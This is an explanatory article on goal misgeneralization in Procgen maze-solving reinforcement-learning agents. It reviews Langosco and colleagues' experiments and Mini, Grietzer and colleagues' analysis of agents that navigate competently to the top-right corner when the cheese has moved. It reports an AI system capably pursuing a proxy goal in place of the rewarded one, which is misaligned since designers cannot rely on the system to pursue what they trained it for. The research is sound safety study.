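# Maze-solving agents that head for the corner instead of the cheese

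## The maze, the mouse and how the agent is trained

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained machine learning system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one it was rewarded for. One of the simplest examples comes from a video game in which a neural network steers a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained such networks on mazes where the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). When they moved the cheese, the networks often still steered the mouse toward the corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues then studied the internal workings of one of these networks (*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, 2023).

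Two of these networks are easy to confuse. One was trained only on mazes with the cheese in the top-right corner square, and it ignores the cheese in new mazes. The other was trained with the cheese anywhere in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right. It also sometimes heads for the corner, but it reaches the cheese more often than not.

### The maze

The maze game belongs to Procgen, a suite of 16 simple video games that the AI company OpenAI built to test whether game-playing agents learn general skills or just memorise levels. A program generates each level from a random seed. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) describes the player in the maze game as a mouse that moves up, down, left or right to find the only piece of cheese. A given move from a given square always has the same result.

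The layouts come from Kruskal's algorithm, a 1956 method for linking a set of points without redundant links. The algorithm starts with a grid of cells, each walled off from its neighbours, and goes through the interior walls in random order. It removes a wall only if no route yet joins the cells on its two sides. At the end, every cell can reach every other, and there are no loops because any wall whose removal would have closed one is still there. So exactly one route without backtracking joins any two cells.

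Each maze is a square whose side length is an odd number drawn uniformly from 3 to 25, counting walls as well as corridors. In the largest, the generator starts from 13×13 cells and opens 168 gaps between them, which makes 337 of the 625 squares open. The game always uses a 25×25 grid and pads the space around smaller mazes. The mouse always starts in the bottom-left corner of the maze, and the top-right corner is always open.

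In the original game the cheese can be on any open square, and a mouse can find it by chance more easily than one might think. Cobbe and colleagues trained a policy that could not see the maze and reported a score of 4, where finding the cheese every time would earn 10. Getting the cheese occasionally is therefore little evidence that a mouse can solve mazes.

### The network

The network that steers the mouse has about 3.5 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At each step it receives a 64×64-pixel colour picture of the whole maze, in which each square is about two and a half pixels wide. It gets no coordinates or map of the walls.

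The picture passes through 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position in its input, so a filter that responds to the colours of the cheese will respond to them anywhere in the maze. Each filter outputs a grid of numbers called a channel, and the numbers are called activations. Some channels midway through the network track the cheese's position. Further layers combine the activations into 15 scores.

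The network has 15 outputs, more than the maze requires, because all the Procgen games share one list of actions, which the code's documentation, *Procgen Benchmark*, describes as combinations of buttons. In the maze, three outputs mean left, three mean right, one means up, one means down, and the other seven do nothing. The network turns its scores into probabilities, each proportional to *e* raised to the score. Adding the probabilities of outputs that have the same effect gives the probabilities of five actions: up, down, left, right and stay. A network with 15 equal scores would therefore stay put 47% of the time and move sideways three times as often as vertically, an initial imbalance that training has to overcome. The whole rule for turning a picture into probabilities over moves is called the policy.

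The network also has no memory of where the mouse has been or where it was heading. Langosco and colleagues based it on an existing design called IMPALA but left out the recurrent part, which would have carried information from one step to the next, and its only input is the current frame. If the mouse seems to stick to a destination, that is because each new frame, taken alone, produces another move toward it. This helps research because anyone can put the mouse on any open square and see what the policy would do there.

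### How the network learns

In reinforcement learning, a network learns from rewards rather than from examples of correct moves. It acts, the game sometimes gives a reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to make moves that led to more reward more probable. The only reward in the maze is for reaching the cheese. Mini and colleagues report that this gives +10 and ends the episode, while a later online write-up of the work lists the reward as +1. The listed training settings include rescaling the rewards, so the discrepancy probably makes little difference to what a network learns.

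A discount factor of 0.999 makes later rewards count for slightly less, so cheese reached after T moves is worth 10 × 0.999^T at the start. That is about 9.5 for a 50-move trip and about 9.0 for a 100-move trip. Ten wasted moves reduce the value by roughly 1%, so the agent has only a weak incentive to take the short way.

The training algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). In each round, the network plays many mazes in parallel for 256 moves each. Besides the policy, the network has a second output, the critic, which estimates how much reward to expect from the current position. PPO compares this estimate with what happened, then raises the probability of moves that went better than expected and lowers the probability of those that went worse. The "proximal" part discourages large changes to the policy: once a move's probability has shifted by about 20% in the favoured direction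 within a round, shifting it further doesn't improve the training objective. A small bonus for randomness keeps the policy from settling on one move too early.

Langosco and colleagues took these settings almost unchanged from Cobbe and colleagues. With four workers running 64 mazes each, a round covers about 65,000 moves, so the full 200 million moves take about 3,000 rounds. A run took around 30 hours on one graphics processor.

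Those moves took place in 100,000 different mazes. Across the Procgen games, Cobbe and colleagues found that agents trained on few levels did far worse on new ones, and that closing the gap could take as many as 10,000 levels. With ten times that many, a network gains little from memorising layouts and has to learn some general way of getting through mazes.

Langosco and colleagues changed where the cheese is placed and trained a series of networks, one for each size of cheese region. The *n*×*n* agent trained in mazes where the cheese was on a random open square within the top-right *n*×*n* squares. Mini and colleagues worked with 15 of these networks, *n* = 1 to 15, but mostly with the 5×5 agent.

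The cheese is in the top-right corner of every maze the 1×1 agent trains on. For the 5×5 agent, it is there only about one time in fifteen, because the generator's wall layout leaves between 13 and 17 open squares in the top-right 5×5 region of any maze larger than 3×3. A mouse that ran to the corner and waited there would often miss the cheese, though it would sometimes pick it up on the way. By the end of training, the 5×5 agent gets the cheese in practically every training maze, so its behaviour outside those mazes is not a sign of unfinished training.

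### The right reward and the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues use "intended objective" to mean the reward that the agent trains on, which here is for reaching the cheese. The "behavioural objective" is what the agent appears to optimize in a new environment. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize something else. That something else is typically a proxy, meaning something that was correlated with reward in training but may not be later. In the maze, the obvious proxy is the top-right corner.

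This differs from a loss of skill. A mouse that gets stuck against a wall in an unfamiliar maze, or moves back and forth between two squares, also misses the cheese, but it isn't navigating competently. Langosco and colleagues call this loss of skill a failure of capability generalization. They argue that misgeneralized goals may be more dangerous, because a capable agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent one can only cause accidents.

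This failure also differs from one caused by a badly written reward. If the designers had wanted the mouse to get the cheese but rewarded it for reaching the corner, a mouse that ran to the corner would earn the full reward, and the designers would be at fault. In the actual experiment, the mouse is rewarded for reaching the cheese wherever it is, and scores zero if it runs past the cheese to the corner. The reward already matches what the designers want, so correcting it can't fix the problem.

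Langosco and colleagues propose a more precise definition of "appears to optimize", which compares two explanations of the path an agent follows. On the "agent" explanation, the path comes from something pursuing one of many possible goals R, so its probability is the sum, over all R, of P(path | R) × P(R). On the "device" explanation, the path comes from a fixed table of reactions with no goal behind it, and its probability is a similar sum over all such tables. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and the agent explanation gives its paths, on average, a higher probability than the device explanation does.

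Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on a bare 20×20 grid, using paths generated by rule instead of by training. The calculated probability of an agent was 0.9999 for paths that led straight to the goal's old position, and about 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they reached a memorised route. The definition therefore separates the two failures in a case where the answer was known beforehand. The researchers concede that the calculations quickly become intractable in larger environments, and the label for the maze networks is based on observing the mouse's behaviour. They accept that other objectives might explain the same behaviour, and consider it enough to show that a plausible proxy exists.

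Langosco and colleagues also name two conditions that goal misgeneralization requires. The training environment must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and there must be a proxy that correlates with the reward in training but not in testing. The mazes meet both. This doesn't guarantee that the network will learn the proxy, but they expect it to when the proxy is easier to learn than the real goal, for instance because it depends on simpler features of the picture.

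Langosco and colleagues credit the idea of using a maze to the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who in 2020 called for a clear demonstration that an agent's capabilities can carry over to a new setting when its objective does not. Hubinger imagined training an agent to reach the end of small mazes, where a green arrow marks the end, and then putting it in a larger maze with the arrow somewhere other than the end. The agent might fail to find its way, go to the end as intended, or travel competently to the arrow.

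In that version the location was the intended goal and the object was the proxy, whereas Langosco and colleagues used the cheese as the goal and the location as the proxy. The roles can swap easily because, if object and location always coincide in training, nothing in the training mazes determines which one the designers intended.

Hubinger worried that the result could be trivial. If the designers give two goals identical reward in training, nobody should be very surprised when the network learns the "wrong" one. This objection applies to the 1×1 agent, but much less to the 5×5 agent, whose training mazes separated the cheese from the corner, though only by a few squares.

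### Where the paths part

We can tell whether a mouse is heading for the cheese or the corner only in mazes where the two lie in different directions. One example is a maze of 9×9 squares, with columns numbered from the left and rows from the bottom. The mouse starts at column 1, row 1. A corridor runs up the left edge to the top row, then along the top to the corner at column 9, row 9. At column 1, row 3, a side passage opens to the right. It runs four squares right, two squares up and two squares back to the left, and ends at the cheese in column 3, row 5. All the other corridors are dead ends.

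The mouse's first two moves are the same whether it is heading for the corner or the cheese. The routes split at column 1, row 3, called the decision square, where the mouse goes up to reach the corner or right to reach the cheese. Some mazes have no decision square. If the cheese were further up the left edge, for example, the mouse would run into it on the way to the corner, and we couldn't tell from its route which one it was heading for. Mini and colleagues discard such mazes when they analyse the agent's choices.

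The step distance is the number of moves along the corridors, and the straight-line distance ignores the walls. The cheese is 8 steps from the decision square. It is two columns over and two rows up, so its straight-line distance is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8. The corner is 14 steps from the decision square, and its straight-line distance is 10.

The step distance between the cheese and the corner is 22, which is 8 plus 14, because in a maze without loops the only route from one to the other leads back through the decision square. The straight-line distance between them is only about 7.2.

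Of the two measures, only the step distance affects the discounted reward. A mouse that maximized only this reward would treat cheese eight moves away the same whether it was just behind the next wall or at the end of a straight corridor.

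## The original experiment: moving the cheese after training

The first maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues used the 1×1 agent. After training, they ran it in mazes from the same generator, but with the cheese on any open square. The cheese had always been in the corner during training, and the agent did no further learning during the test.

The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner. It found its way there through unfamiliar mazes, so it had kept its ability to navigate. Langosco and colleagues report consistent behaviour across ten training runs, each started from a different random seed.

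Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's behavioural objective as navigating to the upper right corner, but an agent that kept moving up and right where possible would behave in much the same way. They did try to separate two such descriptions in CoinRun, another Procgen game, where the player runs and jumps towards a coin. In training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. To find out whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right, they made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, which favours "move right". They describe no matching experiment for the maze.

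A mouse that ignores the cheese will still often run into it. Peli Grietzer, a co-author of the 2023 study of the 5×5 agent, generated runs in 10,000 test mazes and found a decision square in only 5,239 of them. In most of the other 48%, the cheese is on the way to the corner, so any mouse going there will pick it up. If the cheese is worth 10 points, a mouse that ignored it could average up to about 4.8. The definition of goal misgeneralization requires low reward in the new environment, but in these mazes a mouse that ignores the cheese can still earn nearly half the maximum.

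### Letting the cheese move in training

David Krueger, one of the researchers, proposed the series of *n*×*n* agents, which gradually weakens the link between cheese and corner. Langosco and colleagues varied the side length of the training cheese region from 1 to 16 squares and measured each agent's reward in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere.

They plot training reward and test reward as two curves and describe the trend in words. Test reward rises as the region grows, but the agent "still uses location as a proxy until the region is quite large". They don't specify how large. Later measurements give a rough figure for the 5×5 agent, which gets the cheese in about 70% of test mazes with a decision square. Even if it got the cheese in all the other mazes, its average reward would be about 8.5 out of 10.

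Part of the rise in test reward would happen even if the agents' preferences never changed, because a larger training region means that more test mazes have the cheese somewhere it could have been in training. A 5×5 region covers the whole maze in the two smallest of the twelve maze sizes, and a 15×15 region does so in seven. Including larger mazes where the cheese happens to fall inside the region, about 30% of test mazes have the cheese somewhere the 5×5 agent could have found it in training, compared with about 80% for the 15×15 agent. An agent that always got the cheese inside its training region and never outside it would average about 3 points with a 5×5 region and about 8 with a 15×15 region.

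The reward also doesn't show where the mouse went when it missed the cheese. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues counted runs in which the agent died or got stuck separately from runs in which it missed the coin and reached the end of the level. For the maze sweep they plot only reward, so a mouse that got lost on its way to cheese at the bottom right scores the same as one that ran to the corner. An agent trained with a small region could plausibly get lost, because it has had little practice reaching targets low down in a large maze. We need to know where the agents in the middle of the sweep go before we can say that they prefer the corner.

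### Why an imperfect proxy survives

Langosco and colleagues were somewhat surprised that agents kept heading for the corner even after it had become an imperfect proxy for the cheese's location. When the cheese could be anywhere in a 5×5 region, a mouse that only ran to the corner would usually miss it. Training works against such a policy, so one might expect the mouse to learn to head for the cheese wherever it is.

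The training mazes make this result less surprising. The mouse starts at the bottom left, and the cheese is always within a few squares of the top-right corner. In a large maze, the routes to the cheese and to the corner are usually the same for most of the trip. Grietzer expects nearly all decision squares in the 5×5 agent's training mazes to lie inside the 5×5 region, although the team hadn't formally checked for exceptions. If that's right, moving towards the top right is correct until the mouse is almost there, so training reinforces it. The agent needs the cheese's position only for the last few moves. Because the cheese is never far from the corner in training, the agent never loses reward for going to the corner when the cheese is far away.

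The CoinRun results fit this explanation. When Langosco and colleagues trained more CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of levels, 2% was enough to greatly reduce goal misgeneralization. Those levels included coins far from the end, which an agent could miss by running right. In the maze sweep, the cheese moves around in every training maze but stays near the corner unless the region is large. The rewarded object's distance from the proxy seems to matter more than how often the object moves. The two games differ in many other ways, though, so this comparison is only suggestive.

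The same kind of network can learn to pursue an object, so the corner-seeking in the first experiment comes from where the cheese was in training. In a second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere in the maze. They then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time in a sample of 102, leaving out cases where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. Location did not predict the reward in training, and the agent learned to go by appearance, mostly by colour.

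### When a proxy is easier to learn

Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization requires varied training and a proxy for reward. An agent that sees too little variety tends to memorise sequences of moves. Those sequences fail in a new maze, so the agent has no working skill to use in pursuit of the wrong goal. A proxy is needed because, if an agent earns a lot of reward in training, whatever it appears to pursue must at least correlate with reward.

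They consider both conditions easy to meet, since almost any practical task needs varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. They think inductive biases mostly determine whether a network learns the proxy. These are the tendencies of a network and its training algorithm to find some solutions rather than others when several fit the training data.

Those tendencies might favour a proxy partly because its features are simpler. Langosco and colleagues add that a proxy may be denser than the intended objective, so the agent encounters it more often and gets more frequent guidance. They compare this with evolution, which selects for genetic fitness but has produced people who care more about food and love than about the number of their descendants.

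Their clearest case of a dense proxy comes from a game with keys and chests. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. Langosco and colleagues then reversed the ratio. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, even though half the keys were now useless and collecting them delayed its reward.

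The maze is harder to explain this way. The corner isn't denser than the cheese, because each is a single square that the mouse reaches at most once on a direct trip. The corner isn't obviously simpler either. Mazes differ in size, so the top-right corner appears at different places in the picture, and Grietzer points out that finding it takes "sophisticated global computations". But the cheese is a small patch of colour that one convolutional filter can detect anywhere.

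The general direction may be simple to learn. A rule that favours moves up and to the right works over most of a training maze and needs neither the exact corner nor the cheese. We can't tell from the original experiment whether the agents learned this rule first and refined it, or learned something more like a destination. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which studies a later remedy, uses a rebuilt version of the task with mazes of one fixed size. A corner in these mazes always falls on the same pixels, so location should be easier to learn than it was for Langosco's agents.

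### Testing the definition on a grid

After the first public draft of the research, Krueger proposed the more precise definition of goal misgeneralization, which compares the agent and device explanations of a path. The definition uses a method that Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) set out in *Agents and Devices*. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that we can explain the same system either by its mechanism or by its beliefs and goals. We usually find mechanism more helpful for planets and goals more helpful for animals. Orseau and colleagues turn the two kinds of explanation into probability models and use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a system is an agent, based only on its behaviour.

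Langosco and colleagues tried this on a 20×20 grid with four possible moves. In the agent model, every accessible square is a possible goal, and all goals are equally likely beforehand. For a given goal R, the model assumes that the agent usually takes the best step towards it but takes a random step with probability ε. Since ε is unknown, the calculation averages over all its values:

P(path | R) = ∫₀¹ P(path | R, ε) dε

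The device model is much cruder. A device registers only what kind of square comes next in the direction of its last move: empty, wall, start or goal. A fixed table gives its next move for each kind. With four kinds of square and four moves, there are 4⁴ = 256 possible tables, and the model gives them equal weight. It allows for random moves in the same way as the agent model.

The researchers then used rules to generate four kinds of path and calculated how well each model explained them. The middle columns below give negative log probabilities, so a smaller number means the path is more likely under that model.

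| Constructed path | Agent model | Device model | Probability of an agent |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Goal in its usual place, shortest path to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, shortest path to its old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| New starting point, random moves unless the path meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, shortest path to its new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

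The misgeneralizing path scores 14.1 under the agent model and 30 under the device model. The scores are in natural logarithms, so the difference of 15.9 means the path is about 8 million times as likely under the agent model. The path straight to the goal's new location also counts as agent behaviour, and only the reward distinguishes the two, so the definition includes low reward as well as goal-directed behaviour.

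For the path that represents a loss of skill, the agent model scores 72 and the device model 69. The device model does better, by a factor of about 14 if we work back from the published probability. But it does only about as well as assuming pure chance, since fifty random choices among four moves have a negative log probability of 50 × ln 4, or about 69.3. The method labels the path a device mainly because the agent model does even worse.

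Langosco and colleagues ran this test only on the constructed gridworld paths, not on the maze networks. They designed the misgeneralizing path to imitate the behavior they had seen in their maze agents. The table therefore adds no evidence about what the 1×1 or 5×5 agent is pursuing. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues also tested the method only in small gridworlds.

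A more basic objection, from *Discovering Agents* (2022), is that the method fails when a system has only a few possible behaviours, because describing what the system does is then about as short as any description of its goal. The choice at a decision square is such a case. A mouse that goes up instead of right might be heading for the corner, or it might just have a rule for going up at such junctions. We need longer paths, or many different mazes, to tell these explanations apart.

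*Discovering Agents* proposes a different test: changing the consequences of a system's actions to see whether it adapts. Moving the cheese tests for cheese-seeking this way, and the 1×1 agent fails to adapt. To test for corner-seeking, we would have to move the corner. Using mazes of different sizes does this to some extent, since the corner's position in the picture changes.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, gives another definition of the problem, one that doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. They still distinguish a wrong goal from a loss of skill. When they flip one agent's visual input upside down, the agent gets stuck in one place and does nothing coherent, so they don't count this as goal misgeneralization.

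Even if we agree that a mouse is pursuing a goal, its path may not show how to describe that goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises the problem of distinguishing a goal from a more detailed version of it. A mouse that ends up at the top right might be heading for the corner square or for the whole region around it. It might also go for the cheese when the cheese is close and for the corner otherwise. The gridworld calculation can't represent that last goal as a single objective, because each objective is one fixed square. Applied to the 5×5 agent, the calculation could favour the cheese in one maze and the corner in the next without showing why.

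## Where the agent goes in test mazes, and how its choice is measured

When the cheese can be anywhere, the 5×5 agent goes to it in some mazes but not in others. A single run is weak evidence about the policy, because the agent picks each move at random from the policy's probabilities and might act differently next time. Mini and colleagues found sampled runs noisy and had trouble remembering what the agent had done in each part of the maze, so they decided to draw the policy itself.

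### Reading a vector field

A vector field is a picture of a maze with an arrow on every open square. To make one, the researchers put the mouse on each square in turn, without moving the cheese or the walls, and run the network once to get its five action probabilities. They then turn those probabilities into an arrow with two components:

x = P(right) − P(left)

y = P(up) − P(down)

Alex Turner, who supervised the project, gives an example in which the policy moves right with probability 0.7, left with 0.1, up with 0.03 and down with 0.07, and stays put with 0.1. Here x is 0.6 and y is −0.04, so the arrow points right and very slightly down.

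Because the network has no memory, the arrow on a square is the same however the mouse got there. To see where a run will probably end, we can start at the bottom left and follow the arrows. The picture also has arrows on squares the mouse would rarely visit on its own, such as those right next to cheese it usually passes by.

An arrow loses some information, because five probabilities that add up to 1 contain four independent numbers and the arrow keeps only two. If a square has no visible arrow, the mouse might always stay there, or it might go left half the time and right half the time. A policy split evenly between up and right gives a diagonal arrow about 0.71 long, even though the mouse can't move diagonally. At a fork, an arrow like that means the policy is split between the two paths. Mini and colleagues think the pictures are good enough for judging behaviour by eye.

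### What the mouse does in particular mazes

The researchers identify each maze by its random seed. In seed 26,307, the arrows lead through a complicated layout to cheese in the lower part of the maze. In seed 95,942, a simpler maze, they lead to cheese in the bottom-right corner. In all but the smallest training mazes, the cheese was near the top, so the agent can go after cheese in places where it never found any during training.

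The mouse does the opposite in seed 59,195. The cheese is at the bottom left, on the mouse's side of the maze, but from three squares above it, the mouse heads for the top-right corner. It gets there without trouble, so it can find its way through the maze.

Mini and colleagues also compare two mazes in which the cheese is slightly off the route to the top-right corner. The mouse takes a four-square detour to get the cheese in one maze, but doesn't take a two-square detour in the other, where the cheese is farther from the corner.

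In seed 0, the mouse can end up somewhere other than the cheese or the top-right 5×5 block. Away from the cheese, the arrows meet at a dead end on the right-hand side, far below that block. Turner shows arrows leading into a dead end in seed 22 as well. The team had expected a cheese goal and a corner goal, and at first dismissed mazes like seed 0 as exceptions. They later called this a mistake and concluded that the agent's goals are richer than those two.

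The dead ends are hard to interpret. A mouse with a crude habit of moving up and right could easily get stuck in one without having any further goal. But that habit doesn't explain why the policy goes down in the rightmost column of seed 0.

Nobody seems to have counted these runs. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023), a later study of the same network, says the mouse gets stuck in an unexpected place only "very rarely". Even so, we can't assume that every mouse that missed the cheese went to the corner.

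The example mazes also don't show how often the agent pursues the cheese or the corner. Mini and colleagues picked them by hand, from mazes no larger than 18×18, to show the agent competently pursuing both. They warn that the selection gives a "somewhat slanted view", since the network gets the cheese in many test mazes.

### A random sample of mazes

To get a fairer sample, Mini and colleagues drew 10,000 distinct seeds at random from a range of a million and ran the agent once in the maze from each seed. Of these mazes, 5,239 had a decision square, and the agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of those, or about 3,740.

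The team describes this sample inconsistently. According to their paper, they also excluded mazes with the cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares, partly to test behaviour outside the training conditions. Grietzer's earlier write-up of the statistics mentions only the decision-square filter but reports the same 5,239 mazes and the same 71.4%.

This matters because the agent almost always gets cheese that is inside its training region. If a fifth of the 5,239 mazes had cheese there and the agent got all of it, an overall success rate of 71.4% would mean a rate of about 64% in the other mazes. If the paper's description is right, though, 71.4% is the rate for cheese outside the region.

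Mini and colleagues reported a slightly lower figure in their first write-up. They used 8,000 random mazes to fit a statistical model and 2,000 more to check it, and the agent got the cheese in 69.1%. The difference of 2.3 percentage points is a little more than chance would usually produce in samples this large, so the team may have selected the mazes somewhat differently.

The common summary of the maze experiments, that the mouse ignores the cheese, fits the 1×1 agent but not the 5×5 agent. In these 5,239 mazes, a mouse that ignored the cheese and went straight to the corner would have scored 0%.

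With one run per maze, the overall rate would be the same whether the agent had a 71.4% chance of getting the cheese in every maze or always got it in 71.4% of mazes and never in the rest. The vector fields suggest that the chance varies between mazes, and the team's later regressions, which predict the outcome from distances in the maze, support this.

### Long paths and stray moves

Whether the agent reaches the cheese depends on the length of the path as well as on what the agent chose. Suppose an agent has chosen the cheese and makes the right move 98% of the time. It will get through a 5-step path without a mistake about 90% of the time (0.98⁵), but through a 30-step path only about 55% of the time (0.98³⁰). If we looked only at outcomes, we might conclude that the agent cares less about distant cheese, when it has only had more chances to make a mistake.

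This calculation exaggerates the problem, because a mistake doesn't have to end the trip. A mouse that takes one step back along a corridor will probably turn around on the next move, and one that bumps into a wall loses only a little time. Mistakes matter more near a fork, because a mouse that slips back to the decision square has to choose again, with the same probabilities as before.

Before publishing their results, the team asked readers to estimate the probability that this problem would fully explain any effect of step distance. To avoid it, they put the mouse on the decision square and read off the probability that its first move is towards the cheese. This method doesn't require sampling a run, and the number of later moves doesn't directly affect the result. The median probability in the first 100 mazes was 0.81.

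Grietzer and Turner used this measure when they edited mazes by hand, and the team used it again to test changes to the network's activations. They didn't use it for the statistics on the 5,239 mazes, because Grietzer thought collecting the data would take a lot of extra work. So the 71.4% is a rate of arrivals, and we don't know the rate for first moves.

The first move is also an imperfect measure, because a policy could favour the turn towards the cheese and then favour turning back two squares later. To rule that out, we need to look at the arrows along the rest of the path.

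Mini and colleagues also use a measure that covers the whole path while correcting for its length. They multiply the probabilities of the correct moves along a path of *t* steps and take the *t*-th root:

P_path = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_t)^(1/t)

This is the geometric mean of the move probabilities. If every correct move has a probability of 0.98, the result is 0.98 whether the path has 5 steps or 30. When the researchers calculated it for every square of a maze, the unmodified policy scored higher on squares near the route from the start to the top-right corner, as we'd expect from an agent drawn to that corner.

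However, the root can hide the choice we want to measure. For example, a 30-step path might have 29 easy moves, each with a probability of 0.99, and one fork where the policy takes the correct turn only 10% of the time. The mouse will follow this path without a mistake about 7% of the time, but the path scores 0.92. The score is useful for comparing how easily the mouse can get to different squares. The first move at the decision square is a better measure of the choice between cheese and corner.

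### One rate for mazes of very different sizes

The 71.4% also combines results from mazes of very different sizes. In the smallest, the mouse is never more than a few moves from the cheese, while in the largest it may have to cross most of the maze in a direction it rarely needed in training.

Monte MacDiarmid, another member of the team, plotted how often the agent found the cheese against the cheese's horizontal and vertical distance from the corner. The plots use 10,000 mazes with decision squares, including some with cheese in the training region. The agent always found the cheese in those mazes and found it less often in the others. But only large mazes can have cheese far from the corner, so we can't tell from the plots alone how much of the decline comes from distance and how much from maze size.

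The data are also sparse there. MacDiarmid grouped the positions into 5×5 blocks, and the smallest group had only 35 mazes. If the agent succeeded in about half of them, the margin of error would be around 17 percentage points.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a final project for ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers, gives a better idea of how much the rate can vary. The author ran the agent in 1,000 mazes of 15×15 squares with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, as part of an experiment on switching off one of the network's channels. The unmodified agent found the cheese 40% of the time. Some of those successes may have been accidental, because the author doesn't mention excluding mazes where the route to the top-right corner passes through the bottom-right one.

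The author chose 15×15 mazes because success in 25×25 mazes with the cheese at the bottom right was "extremely low", but gives no figure. When a reader asked Mini and colleagues how often the agent got cheese at the top left and bottom right of the largest mazes, Turner replied that the team didn't have answers to all such questions. So we have a good estimate of how the agent does on average over a mixture of mazes, but only a rough idea of how badly it does in the hardest ones.

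## Which distances predict cheese or corner

The 5×5 agent is much more likely to get the cheese in some test mazes than in others. After watching videos of the mouse, Mini and colleagues suspected that a few distances explain much of the difference. The mouse seemed more likely to get the cheese when the cheese was close to the mouse, and when it was close to the top-right corner. They suspected that both straight-line distance and the number of moves mattered.

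Turner had wanted to test the last idea since before the project began. An agent that maximized the discounted reward would choose based only on the number of moves. Peli Grietzer analyzed the statistics for the 5,239 test mazes that had a decision square.

### From distances to a probability

Grietzer used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from measurements. Here the outcome is whether the mouse got the cheese. The method multiplies each measurement by a coefficient, adds up the results and a constant called the intercept, and converts the total, z, into a probability:

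P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

A total of 0 gives a 50% probability that the mouse gets the cheese, 2 gives 88% and −2 gives 12%. If a distance has a negative coefficient, the mouse is less likely to get the cheese as that distance grows.

The fitting procedure finds the coefficients that make the observed outcomes most probable. Grietzer added L1 regularization, a penalty on the total size of the coefficients that tends to set those of unhelpful variables to zero. Grietzer fitted each model on a random 80% of the mazes and used it to predict the outcomes in the other 20%, then repeated this with many random splits and averaged the results.

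The score is accuracy, the share of a model's predictions that are correct. A model predicts cheese when the probability it gives to cheese is above 50%. Always predicting cheese would give an accuracy of 71.4%, which is the baseline.

A distance can affect where the mouse goes without making predictions more accurate. For example, if a longer path cuts the mouse's chance of reaching the cheese from 90% to 60%, cheese is still the better prediction for both paths, so knowing the path length doesn't improve accuracy.

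### Eleven candidates, one at a time

Ten of the eleven candidate variables are distances between two of four places in the maze: the cheese, the decision square, the top-right square and the top-right 5×5 region. Grietzer used every pair except the top-right square and the top-right region, and measured each of the five both in steps and in a straight line.

The eleventh variable is the cheese's distance from the bottom-left corner of the 25×25 game grid, including any padding. Each position on this grid is always at the same place in the picture, whatever the size of the maze. This variable is therefore a rough test of whether the agent responds to the cheese's position in the picture instead of its position in the maze.

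Grietzer first fitted a separate model to each variable:

| Variable | Accuracy |
| --- | ---: |
| Cheese to top-right 5×5 region, straight line | 77.5% |
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | 77.3% |
| Cheese to decision square, straight line | 76.1% |
| Cheese to decision square, steps | 75.4% |
| Cheese to top-right 5×5 region, steps | 73.5% |
| Cheese to top-right square, steps | 73.2% |
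| *Baseline: always predict cheese* | *71.4%* |
| Cheese's distance from bottom left of game grid | 71.3% |
| Decision square to top-right square, straight line | 71.2% |
| Decision square to top-right square, steps | 70.9% |
| Decision square to top-right 5×5 region, steps | 70.8% |
| Decision square to top-right 5×5 region, straight line | 70.8% |

All six variables that beat the baseline measure how far the cheese is from the decision square or the top right, and all six have negative coefficients. The four distances from the decision square to the top right do slightly worse than the baseline, so the models that used them were wrong more often than right when they predicted a miss.

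The top two variables measure almost the same thing, and the gap between them is about ten mazes in the whole sample. We can't tell from this whether the corner square or the region around it matters more.

The straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner predicts the outcome about four percentage points better than the number of steps between them. This makes some sense, because the episode ends when the mouse reaches the cheese, so it never has to walk from one to the other.

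The failure of the game-grid variable is hard to interpret. The variable partly tracks closeness to the top-right corner (its correlation with the cheese's straight-line distance from that corner is −0.55), but it treats some very different positions as equal. In the largest maze, cheese in the top-left corner is 24 squares from the bottom left, and so is cheese 17 columns across and 17 rows up. The first is 24 squares from the top-right corner and the second only about 10. An agent could therefore respond to fixed positions in the picture without this variable showing it.

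### Three distances in one model

Grietzer then fitted models with several variables at once and settled on three distances. Together they predict the outcome with 82.4% accuracy:

z = 1.355 − 1.405 × (cheese to corner, straight line) − 0.577 × (decision square to cheese, steps) − 0.516 × (decision square to cheese, straight line)

Mini and colleagues don't give the units, but the distances can't be in squares. If they were, each would be at least 1 in any maze with a decision square, so z could never be higher than about −1.1. The model would then predict a miss in every maze and be right only 28.6% of the time.

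The team must have rescaled the distances, most likely by standardizing them, which means subtracting each variable's average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies. The coefficients fit this explanation, because if the distances are standardized and z roughly follows a bell curve, the model implies that the mouse gets the cheese in about 71% of mazes, which matches the actual rate.

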